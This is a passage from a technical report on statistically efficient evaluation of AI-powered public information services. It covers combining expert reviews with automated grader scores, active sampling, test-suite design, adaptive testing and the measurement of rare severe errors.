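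The main practical difficulty is that the operator has to know *r*² before starting. If a pilot study estimates it at 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, then 65 reviews and 2,000 grades give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. Pilots are often too small to rule out such an error. With 50 labels and a measured *r*² of 0.34, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.55, so matching the precision of 200 reviews could take anywhere from about 90 to 175. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values. An operator can also recalculate *r*² partway through and review more answers if it is lower than expected, as long as the software draws the extra answers at random too.

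### Why known probabilities keep the estimate unbiased

Kim uses what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator. It starts with a prediction of the expert verdict for every answer. In the benefits example, experts passed 91.7% of the answers that the grader passed and 21.1% of those it failed, so the prediction is 0.917 or 0.211. When an expert has reviewed the answer, the estimator adds a correction:

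contribution = prediction + (expert verdict − prediction) / probability of review

The estimated accuracy is the average contribution over all the graded answers. Suppose each answer has a 4% chance of expert review, so any correction is multiplied by 25. An answer that the grader passed contributes the prediction, 0.917, if no expert reviews it, about 3.0 if an expert passes it, and about −22 if an expert fails it. Because a correction is applied one time in 25 and multiplied by 25, each answer contributes, on average, exactly the score an expert would have given it, however bad the prediction was.

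"Doubly robust" means the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the review probabilities are right. Here the operator sets the review probabilities, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are wrong. In most other studies with missing data, researchers have to guess why some values are missing. When every answer is equally likely to be reviewed, the method is essentially prediction-powered inference written out one answer at a time.

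Answers can have different probabilities of expert review if each reviewed answer is weighted by the inverse of its probability. An answer with a 2% chance of review gets a weight of 50, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of 10. The estimate stays unbiased if the software records the probabilities and every answer has some chance of review.

### Sending more reviews to topics where the grader is weak

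Graders are often much better at some things than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. Checking the strong areas as often as the weak ones seems wasteful.

If expert verdicts vary equally in every topic, the best review rate for a topic is proportional to √(1 − *r*²). Kim works through a case with 500 graded answers in each of two topics, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. To match 200 expert reviews, experts should review 6.5% of answers in the first topic and 12.1% in the second, or 33 and 61 answers, for a total of 94. Reviewing both topics at the same rate would take about 101 reviews.

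That is a saving of about 7%. In the cases Kim examined, the largest saving was 12.9%, when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. A poor allocation can add far more reviews than a good one saves. For example, reviewing 30% of the strong topic and 9% of the weak one also reaches the target, but takes 195 reviews.

Sending experts mostly answers that the grader failed is a good way to find mistakes but a bad way to estimate accuracy. In the benefits example, the grader passed 91% of answers, so most of the uncertainty about overall accuracy lies among those. Even with the right weights, the previous section's sample of 100 passed and 100 failed answers has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, the same as 200 random reviews without a grader. A proportional split of 182 passed and 18 failed answers reduces it to 2.1 points. The best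 split reviews failed answers at about one and a half times the rate of passed ones, but saves less than 2% of the reviews compared with the proportional split.

One review rate for everything is therefore a sensible default for estimating a single accuracy figure. Uneven sampling makes more sense for other goals. An operator who wants a separate figure for immigration questions needs enough reviews of immigration answers, even if they are a small part of the traffic. The search for rare severe errors also calls for a different sample. To compare two versions of a service with Arawjo's paired tests, an operator needs experts to review both versions' answers to each sampled question.

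### The cheapest mix of reviews and grades

Under Kim's formula, many combinations of reviews and grades reach the same precision. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out which one is cheapest.

Let *V* be the variance of the expert verdict and *E* the average squared gap between the grader and the expert. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *E* is simply the share of answers on which they disagree. A review costs *C*, a grade costs *c*, and experts review a share *p* of the *T* graded answers. Then

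error variance = (*V* − *E* + *E*/*p*) / *T*

cost = *T* × (*C* × *p* + *c*)

With a fixed budget, the number of graded answers is the budget divided by (*C* × *p* + *c*). Substituting this into the first equation gives

error variance = (*C* × *p* + *c*) × (*V* − *E* + *E*/*p*) / budget

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *p*. The term *C* × *p* × (*V* − *E*) grows as experts review a larger share, because the budget then covers fewer answers. The term *c* × *E*/*p* shrinks, because each review has to stand in for fewer unreviewed answers. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

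*p* = √( (*c*/*C*) × *E* / (*V* − *E*) )

The benefits service is 85% accurate, so *V* is 0.1275. The grader disagreed with experts on 9.5% of answers, so *E* is 0.095. If an expert review costs $20 and a grade costs 2 cents, the best rate of expert review is √(0.001 × 0.095/0.0325), or 5.4%.

A budget of $4,000 would pay for 200 reviews alone or, at the best rate, 196 reviews and about 3,630 grades. Replacing four reviews with these grades reduces the error variance by about 23% and the standard error from 2.5 to 2.2 points. If the operator also recalibrates the grades, as PPI++ in effect does, the squared error drops to about 0.085, the best rate falls to 4.4%, and the reduction in error variance grows to about 31%.

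The operator does not need to find the exact best rate. In this example, any rate from 2% to 20% reduces the error variance by roughly 20% or more. The relative prices of human reviews and model grades matter more. Williams and colleagues paid about 75 times as much for a human review as for a model grade. At those prices, experts should review about 20% of answers, which reduces the error variance by only 15%.

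Under the rule, an operator whose grader is too inaccurate should drop it and have experts review every sampled answer. Here the cutoff is disagreement with experts on about 12.7% of answers, so the grader in the report's first example, which disagreed on 13%, would be rejected. This is too strict, because the rule gives the grader's verdicts full weight. With a PPI++ weight, each expert label used with that grader would be as informative as up to about 1.4 expert labels used without it.

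### Reviewing uncertain answers more often

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an active version, in which experts are more likely to review answers that the grader is more likely to get wrong. The best probability of review is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which experts review every answer. If the grader is wrong on 36% of one kind of answer and 4% of another, experts should review the first kind at three times the rate of the second.

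Reviewing doubtful grades more often can save much more than allocating reviews by topic, provided that the operator can tell which grades are doubtful. Suppose the benefits grader is wrong on 2.5% of easy answers, which are 80% of the total, and on 37.5% of hard ones, so that it is still wrong on 9.5% overall. The best review rates are then 2.8% for easy answers and 10.7% for hard ones. The table compares three policies with spending the same money on expert reviews alone. The last column shows the results if the division into easy and hard is meaningless and the grader is wrong on 9.5% of both groups.

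| Policy | Change in error variance if the groups are right | If the groups are meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every answer | −23% | −23% |
| Active rates | −49% | +3% |
| Halfway between the two | −44% | −15% |

With meaningless groups, active sampling is slightly worse than not using the grader. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is less precise because of answers that the operator wrongly considers safe. These answers have a low chance of review, so a mistake that an expert finds in one gets a very large weight, and the estimate varies a lot with how many of these mistakes happen to be in the sample.

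This risk is realistic because operators usually get the uncertainty from the grader itself. If a grader gives a probability *g* that an answer is correct, the natural measure of its expected squared error is *g* × (1 − *g*). If it assigns a 99% probability to answers that are correct only 80% of the time, those answers would get about a quarter of the reviews they should. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the extra variance stays small unless the policy is overconfident about answers where the grader makes large errors. Lowering the grader's confidence on every answer is safer but eventually leads back to reviewing everything.

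Compared with fully active sampling, the halfway policy in the table gives up little when the scores are good and loses much less when they are bad. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) develop a more careful version in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. Their method chooses the mix of uniform and active sampling according to the quality of the uncertainty scores, and it ensures that the estimate is never less precise than with uniform sampling. They found the method useful on real survey and social science data, and with reliable scores it usually beat ordinary active sampling.

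The real-data results in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* are mixed. The best result came from 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points, active sampling needed about 40% of the budget required with the expensive rater alone. However, the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. Another model's verdicts are probably easier for a grader to predict than those of a doctor or a benefits adviser.

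The test closest to an information service used human labels of whether each answer was correct and whether its cited document supported it. Active sampling and sampling at a fixed rate both improved on human labels alone, but active sampling was only slightly better. The two performed about equally on an image-recognition test. On a test of summaries, the grader was so weak that even perfect knowledge of its errors helped little. In several of these tests, though, perfect knowledge would have helped a great deal, so the main obstacle was poor uncertainty scores.

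An operator also needs some expert labels to set the rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried having the expensive rater label the first 200 examples, and also tried reusing settings from earlier comparisons of other models, which produced larger savings. Reusing settings is a good option for operators who evaluate a service repeatedly. If the service has changed since last quarter, last quarter's labels may give a biased correction. Using them only to decide which answers to review may make the new estimate less precise, but cannot bias it.

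*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to rankings of several models, where the evaluator uses earlier results to decide which pair to compare next. In synthetic experiments, the method reduced costs by up to 53% without losing precision. The paper also proves that the evaluator must continue some random sampling indefinitely unless the grader is perfect. This is a good reason for an information service to keep a minimum review rate on every topic, including those where the grader has done well for months.

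I would start with a fixed review rate of around 5% and record the grader's uncertainty for each answer. Once a few hundred expert labels show that uncertain grades are wrong more often, the operator can move partway towards active sampling.

### The factor-of-two limit

All of these savings depend on the squared correlation. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts it cannot exceed 0.5 when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. The grader's accuracy here is the share of answers on which it agrees with the experts, and the theorem requires this to be at least half. The grader can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − 0.5), or two, however many answers it scores.

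Suppose a service answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly. A grader that is no more accurate than the service makes at least 150 mistakes, as many as a program that passes every answer. A grader that makes 150 mistakes is most informative if it fails all 150 wrong answers and 150 correct ones. The squared correlation is then 0.41, so each expert label is worth 1.7 labels. If the grader instead misses 75 wrong answers and fails 75 correct ones, the squared correlation is 0.17 and each expert label is worth 1.2.

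In the most favourable pattern, the value of a label is twice the accuracy of the service, so it approaches two as accuracy approaches 100%. Dorner and colleagues also prove that PPI++ is already the most precise unbiased method for random samples of pass-or-fail verdicts, so changing the correction formula would not help.

The limit is much tighter if the grader is right only on questions that the service also gets right. If the questions have two possible answers and the grader marks the service by comparing its answers with the grader's own, each label is worth at most 1.125 labels. This is an extreme case, but an operator who grades the service with a weaker version of the same model could come close to it.

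Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on MT-Bench. The value of a label stayed below two, often well below, especially on MMLU. The only exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. In the earlier studies of prediction-powered inference that they reviewed, gains rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

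Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the value of a label rose slightly above two for a model about five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for stronger models. Analyzing each subject separately made little difference. The value was below two in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and exceeded two in only 6 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the weaker GPT-4.

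### Can references, tools or rubrics get around the limit?

The theorem assumes that the grader is no more accurate than the service, but this can fail because checking an answer can be easier than writing one. A grader with an expert's reference answer, a search tool or a detailed rubric may be more accurate than a service that uses a stronger model. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this exception and add that many applications use weaker models to save money, so operators can often choose a stronger grader.

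The grader has to be considerably more accurate than the service, though. If it makes a fraction *f* as many mistakes as the service, the limit becomes 2/*f*. To make each label worth five, a grader has to be wrong on at most 6% of answers when the service is wrong on 15%, and on at most 2% when the service is wrong on 5%. The limit is a best case, and the real gain can be much smaller. The benefits grader makes 63% as many mistakes as the service, which gives a limit of 3.2, but each label is worth only about 1.5. The grader also has to be compared with the whole service, including the guidance it retrieves, so a powerful model without that guidance may judge benefits answers less accurately than a modest model with it.

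**Reference answers** have the strongest evidence behind them. In Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.81 when given an expert reference for questions it had answered wrongly. The correlation between two sets of pass-or-fail verdicts is at least as high as a positive kappa, so the squared correlation was at least 0.66, and each label would be worth about three, which exceeds the factor of two. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.59, which guarantees a value of only about 1.5. Both figures are probably too high, because the study left out unclear cases.

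But references use expert time too. Each finance question and its reference took about an hour to prepare, as long as six of the ten-minute reviews in the earlier illustration. A reference can save at most one review each time the operator tests a version of the service on that question, so it takes at least six tests to recover that time. References are therefore worth preparing for a fixed test suite that the operator runs after every change. They help little with live traffic, where most questions are new and have no reference.

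Giving graders **sources and search tools** does not require an expert for each question, but the gains are less certain. Kumar and colleagues found that giving graders the source text raised their balanced accuracy to about 80%. If a grader did equally well on whole answers from a service that is 85% accurate, each expert label would be worth between 1.2 and 2.5 labels used without the grader. The upper bound follows from a result by Dorner and colleagues, who show that the squared correlation between grader and expert cannot exceed sensitivity + specificity − 1. In their experiments, the true value was usually much closer to the lower bound. The best claim-checking methods compared by Wang and colleagues, which searched the open web using a small model, reached 65%, which would make each expert label worth at most 1.4.

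**Rubrics** are harder to assess, because studies seldom report the squared correlation for the final verdict. They should help when each criterion, such as whether an answer gives the right deadline, is easier to check than the whole question is to answer. They help less with faults that nobody listed, as in the Polish legal examination described earlier.

Even so, a rubric lets the operator use expert time more selectively. Experts could check the deadline criterion on a small random sample and spend most of their time on whether the advice suits the user's circumstances. Kim's formula can set a separate number of reviews for each criterion, since the grader may have a squared correlation of 0.8 on one and 0.1 on another. This works best when experts can judge a criterion from a short extract, because an expert who has to read the whole answer will save less time than the formula suggests.

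## Choosing test questions for breadth, repeatability and rare errors

A test suite is the set of questions an operator uses to evaluate a service. These questions have to resemble what the public asks and include the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

### Where the questions come from

| Source | Main cost | Realism | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User logs | Removing personal details, writing reference answers | High | People who gave up or never used the service, new rules, rare dangerous cases |
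| Cases written by experts | Often an hour or more of expert time each | Moderate | Vague wording, missing details, users' misunderstandings |
| Questions a model generates from official documents | Pennies each, plus expert checks | Low | Questions the documents don't answer, answers that combine several pages |
| Past failures | Little, once someone has found them | Real but one-sided | Kinds of error nobody has noticed yet |

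A parent whose childcare code has expired might type "nursery says code run out what now". An expert writing a test case would probably include the child's age, the parents' earnings and the date they last confirmed their details. A model working from the guidance page might generate "How often must parents reconfirm their details?" That question shares most of its words with the page, so the service's search step finds the right passage easily. A service can therefore do very well on generated questions and still answer the parent's question poorly.

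Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that leading models score close to the maximum on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but that those scores do not necessarily carry over to real use, where people vary their phrasing and the context they give.

Past failures are good for checking that a fix has worked, but they distort an accuracy figure. To build *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks released in November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used social media posts of models making silly mistakes to work out which basic skills to test. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model fails on easy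 questions in general.

A sensible test suite for an information service bases the wording and mix of its questions on user logs. Experts then add cases missing from the logs, and generated questions make the suite larger once someone has checked them. Questions the service previously answered wrongly belong in a separate list that does not count towards the headline score. A new service has no logs, but it can reasonably use call-centre records and website searches instead for the first few months.

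### Coverage tables and weights

A coverage table divides possible questions by topic, type of user and difficulty, and records how many questions of each kind the suite contains. Ten topics, four types of user and three levels of difficulty make 120 cells, so ten questions per cell would take 1,200 questions. Most operators will have to merge some cells. Merging groups that face the same rules, such as employees aged 25 and 40, is safer than merging groups that face different ones, such as employees and the self-employed.

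Difficulty is the hardest column to fill in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used results from 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned, according to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes its February 2026 guidance on benchmark statistics, AI 800-3. Operators should therefore check experts' guesses against earlier results or use a more objective measure, such as the number of rules an answer has to combine.

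The test suite does not need to match the proportions of real traffic, because the operator can correct for the difference afterwards by weighting the accuracy on each group of questions by that group's share of traffic.

Take a benefits service tested on 600 questions.

| Kind of question | Share of traffic | Questions in suite | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, amounts and forms | 70% | 200 | 95% |
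| Changes of circumstances | 25% | 200 | 80% |
| Cases that turn on immigration status | 5% | 200 | 60% |

The plain average is 78.3%, which badly understates the service's accuracy for the public. The weighted figure is 0.70 × 95% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.05 × 60%, or 89.5%. Its standard error is

√( sum of share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / questions in the group )

which is 1.3 points. A random sample of 600 real questions would give almost the same precision overall, but only about 30 of them would concern immigration status. The standard error for that group would then be 8.9 points instead of 3.5. In this example the operator gets a usable figure for a small, vulnerable group at almost no cost to the overall estimate. The cost can be larger with very uneven weights, which increase the variance, as Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, note in a survey of 119 papers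 on cheaper evaluation.

Weights go out of date faster than answers do. If the share of immigration cases doubled to 10% and simple questions fell to 65%, accuracy would drop to 87.8% even though the service had not changed. Publishing each group's accuracy alongside the total lets readers apply their own weights. Weighting cannot help with a cell that has no questions, and it assumes that the test questions in each cell are about as hard as the real ones.

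### Asking more questions or asking them again

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, an operator who can afford 1,000 graded answers has to choose between asking 1,000 questions once each and asking 200 questions five times each. With *Q* questions and *R* runs of each,

standard error = √( between-question variance / *Q* + within-question variance / (*Q* × *R*) )

Between-question variance measures how much questions differ in how often the service gets them right. Within-question variance measures how much the result changes from run to run on the same question. For example, if a service is 90% accurate, a pass-or-fail verdict has a total variance of 0.09, which could consist of 0.07 between questions and 0.02 within them.

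| Design | Graded answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | 0.95 points |
| 200 questions, five times each | 1,000 | 1.92 points |
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 2.12 points |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 1.87 points |

Asking 1,000 questions once gives half the standard error of asking 200 questions five times. The 200 questions would leave more error however many times they were repeated, because repetition provides no information about the questions the operator left out.

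NIST's guidance explains why some evaluators reach a different conclusion. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in the suite, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the between-question term disappears, and both designs with 1,000 answers have a standard error of 0.45 points. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An information service needs the generalized figure because its users will ask questions that are not in the suite.

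The relative size of the two variances depends on the task. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid, more of the variation came from repeated runs of the same question. An operator can check which pattern applies by running about 50 questions several times before choosing a design.

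Repetition is still worth buying when questions are expensive and runs are cheap. Minimizing the error for a fixed budget, by the same algebra that gave the best rate of expert review, leads to

*R* = √( (within-question variance / between-question variance) × (cost of a question / cost of a run) )

If a question and its reference answer cost $100, and generating and grading an answer costs 10 cents, the best number of runs per question is about 17. If an expert has to read each answer at $20 each, the best number is about one. In both cases, even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only 12%.

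Repeating each question helps more when an operator compares two versions of a service on the same questions. Both versions tend to struggle with the same questions, so most of the variance between questions cancels out and the noise between runs matters more. If the correlation in difficulty between the versions is 0.9, asking each version 200 questions once gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference in accuracy. Asking each question five times reduces the standard error to 1.05 points.

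### When consistency is the thing to measure

A service with 90% accuracy might always answer the same 90% of questions correctly and always get the rest wrong, or it might have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. If five people ask the same question, the chance that all five get a correct answer is 90% in the first case but only 59% in the second. The two cases need different fixes, and evaluators cannot distinguish them by running each question only once.

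Humanity's First Exam contains 544 questions, in text and images, arranged in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on it. They compared how often each model could solve a task at least once with how often it succeeded consistently, both across repeated runs and across the variants in a family.

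The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single run and solved every family at least once. They consistently solved an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the top model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

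These percentages do not apply to a tax or benefits service. Selecting questions that models had already failed lowered the scores, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to a service that handles only text. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The evidence does show convincingly that even the best current models can score high on single runs and still answer inconsistently across repeated runs.

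An operator could easily copy this design by writing a family of four versions of each of its most important questions, changing the wording or one irrelevant detail, and running each version several times. It could then report the share of families with no errors. Each family should count as one question in the overall accuracy figure. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for estimating how many rewordings a stable result needs. The fact-checking organization Full Fact also used repeated questions in its checks on public information.

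### Shortening the test

Operators who test after every change want a shorter suite, and many researchers have borrowed methods from school and medical examinations. Item response theory models the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly. In its two-parameter form,

probability correct = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the ability of the test-taker, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, one with an ability of 2.25 has a 90% chance.

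The information that a question provides about ability is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a correct answer. For *a* = 1, this is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.09 when *P* is 90%, so a question that a model will almost certainly get right provides little information. An adaptive test therefore updates the estimate of ability after each answer and picks the unused question that provides the most information at that estimate. It stops when the standard error is small enough.

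Zheng, Jiang and colleagues tried this on 38 models in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national test for medical students. More than 40,000 students had already answered the questions, which gave reliable values for *a* and *b*. The adaptive test needed 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from all 2,815. Strong models needed more, up to 73, because few of the questions were hard for them.

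Most of the nearly 99% saving came from accepting a less precise estimate than the full bank of 2,815 questions gives. In the study's simulations, reaching a given precision took an average of 89 random questions or 58 adaptively selected ones, so adaptive selection reduced the number needed by about a third. The adaptive test also ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This was partly luck, because several models were within 0.01 of each other in ability and the test's typical error was 0.15.

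Other studies report similar savings. In 2024 tinyBenchmarks, an early and influential method, used item response theory to estimate a full benchmark score from a small selection of questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes metabench, a 2025 method that selected questions from six benchmarks using the records of more than 5,000 models. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a reduction of up to 90% from adaptive selection, but notes that such methods usually need a bank of questions with known difficulty, which may not exist for new or safety-critical tasks. A benefits service, for example, does not have answers from 40,000 students with which to calibrate its questions.

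A more serious problem arises when a new system makes mistakes that earlier ones did not. Suppose every earlier version of a service answered the question about appeal deadlines correctly. Because the question did not separate those versions, a method trained on their results would drop it. If the next version gets appeal deadlines wrong, the short test will not detect the error. An adaptive test has the same weakness, since a model that has done well on hard questions is no longer given easy ones. Zheng and colleagues caution that language models can succeed on complex questions and miss basic safety-critical knowledge, the pattern that Humanity's First Exam was built to find.

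*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a subset of questions, using 19 benchmarks. Choosing questions at random and using regression to predict the missing results beat most methods that selected questions more carefully. The methods predicted much less accurately when the new model was stronger than the models used to fit them, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails when evaluators need it most, on new models of unknown capability.

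Ling and colleagues' survey found that on several popular benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to the full set, but it found no reduction that is safe for every benchmark. A subset that keeps the overall ranking can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Random sampling often works about as well as other selection methods, and it needs no records of earlier models.

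For an information service, the best short test is probably a random selection of questions from each part of the coverage table, plus every question that could expose a severe error. The operator can run this test daily and keep the full suite for model changes and major releases. Adaptive testing is better suited to screening many candidate models on general medical or legal knowledge, where a calibrated question bank exists and software can mark the answers.

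### Rare severe errors

Suppose experts read 3,000 random answers and find no severe errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3/3,000

Finding no severe errors in 3,000 answers shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. A service that answers 100,000 questions a month could still make nearly 100 severe errors in that time. Reviewing the 3,000 answers at 10 minutes each would take 500 hours, and showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 would take ten times as long. If an automated grader reviews the answers instead and misses half of all severe errors, the same result shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 500.

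An operator can learn more from the same number of reviews by oversampling questions where severe errors are likely, then weighting each result to correct for the oversampling. The same kind of weighting is used when experts review some answers at higher rates than others.

Suppose 2% of questions concern risky matters such as overdoses or appeal deadlines, and 2% of the answers to those questions contain a severe error. The table compares a random sample of 3,000 answers with a sample of 1,500 answers to risky questions and 1,500 to ordinary ones. Standard errors are per 10,000 answers.

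| | Random sample | Half risky, half ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary answers fail 1 time in 10,000 (true rate 5 per 10,000)* | | |
| Severe errors experts can expect to find | 1.5 | 30 |
| Standard error | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| *Ordinary answers never fail (true rate 4 per 10,000)* | | |
| Severe errors experts can expect to find | 1.2 | 30 |
| Standard error | 3.7 | 0.7 |

Oversampling risky questions finds many more errors to study in both cases, but how much it improves precision depends on how concentrated the errors are. If only risky questions fail, the weighted sample is as precise as a random sample about 25 times its size. This falls to about 2.4 times if ordinary questions also fail occasionally, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from them.

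In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in school mathematics problems. They varied the names and numbers in nine problem templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures often clustered around a single value. One model, gpt-oss-20b, multiplied correctly with most fractions, but 82% of its failures on one template occurred when the fraction was 2/7.

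Their method starts with uniform sampling, notes which values appear in the failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. It keeps some uniform sampling so that no version becomes nearly impossible to select. In the best case, this reduced the number of answers needed for the same precision by a factor of 156. For every other pairing of model and template, the factor was about 17 or less, and it was close to 1 where failures were common and spread out. The method also distinguished models that a normal test would treat as equal, such as two with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one template.

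These were small models solving puzzles that software could mark instantly, and each answer was a majority vote over several runs. An information service could not have experts label tens of thousands of answers to find where its failures cluster. It would have to rely on specialists to judge which topics are risky, and they may be wrong. If experts find no severe errors among the 1,500 ordinary answers, the rate there could still be 1 in 500, which is a weaker guarantee than 3,000 random answers would give. An operator who mainly wants an upper limit on the rate of severe errors should therefore keep most of the sample broad.

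In targeted stress tests, testers write the most dangerous questions they can think of, such as one about sick pay in which the user mentions an overdose halfway through, and check whether the service fails. These tests don't estimate the overall failure rate. Broadwater (2026) proposes a version, adapted from the stress testing of machinery, that runs identical prompts many times under controlled conditions to find failures that a broad benchmark would miss. If a question produces no failures in 300 runs, the operator can say that the service fails on it less than about 1% of the time.

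A stress test can show that a dangerous error is possible, check whether a fix has worked, and estimate the failure rate for each question it includes. It cannot show how often the public will encounter such errors, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to ask those questions. Operators should report stress-test results separately from the accuracy figure, because an average of the two would measure neither accuracy nor the stress-test failure rate.

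### Wrong, outdated and leaked questions

Errors in reference answers distort estimates of rare errors far more than they distort overall scores. If 3% of references are wrong, a perfect service will score about 97%. But if 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong and 1 reference in 100 is wrong, the faulty references cause about ten out of every eleven apparent failures. An expert should therefore check the reference whenever a service seems to have made a severe error.

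Comparing results from several systems helps to find bad reference answers. If strong systems fail a question that weak ones pass, the most likely explanations are a wrong reference answer or ambiguous wording. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* describes work by Land and Bikel that uses item response theory to flag such questions, and NIST recommends looking for them by checking for unusual difficulty estimates. Neither method will catch a wrong reference answer that every system agrees with.

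Rules change on known dates, so each question should record its source page, the date an expert last checked it and its expiry date. Software can flag a question as soon as its source page changes. After revising the suite, the operator should run both the old and new versions of the service on it. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the service or the questions.

Leakage occurs when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. Official guidance in the training data is not leakage, since the service is supposed to use it. The main defence is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of theirs. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers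 cannot see.

Test questions are hard to keep secret because an operator who tests a supplier's model has to send it the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that used cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy. Most information services will have to settle for a contract that forbids training on their data and a supply of new questions. If a model scores higher on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones may have leaked.

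Test questions probably leak most often within the operator's own team. If developers read the failed questions and adjust the prompt until the service passes, they have tuned the service to the test, even if the model never changed. Keeping part of the suite hidden from developers prevents this, for the same reason that a grader needs separate answers for tuning and validation.

### Whether the suite measures what it claims to

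A test suite can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are correct, current and secret. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published guidance on automated tests. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before choosing questions. It distinguishes tests that lack *construct validity*, because they do not measure the intended ability, from tests that lack *external validity*, because their results do not carry over to real conditions.

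NAAIMES also warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour questions that a machine can score easily. For an information service, these are questions whose answer is a single date or amount. A suite of 1,000 such questions would measure how well the service looks up facts, but provide little evidence about how it handles a user who has misunderstood which benefit they receive.

Zheng and colleagues checked this for their medical test. They compared models' ability on the multiple-choice questions with their scores on 141 open-ended questions based on real health records, and found a correlation of 0.83. This supports the broad ranking, but the 34 models ranged from very weak to very strong, and scores on almost any two medical tests would correlate across such a range. The correlation does not show that multiple-choice scores can separate two good models. Language models also graded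 the open-ended answers, so the check has the weaknesses of automated grading.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for individual questions, so that others can test whether a benchmark's questions measure one coherent ability or partly reflect formatting quirks and leaked data. Others cannot run these tests if a service reports only a total score.

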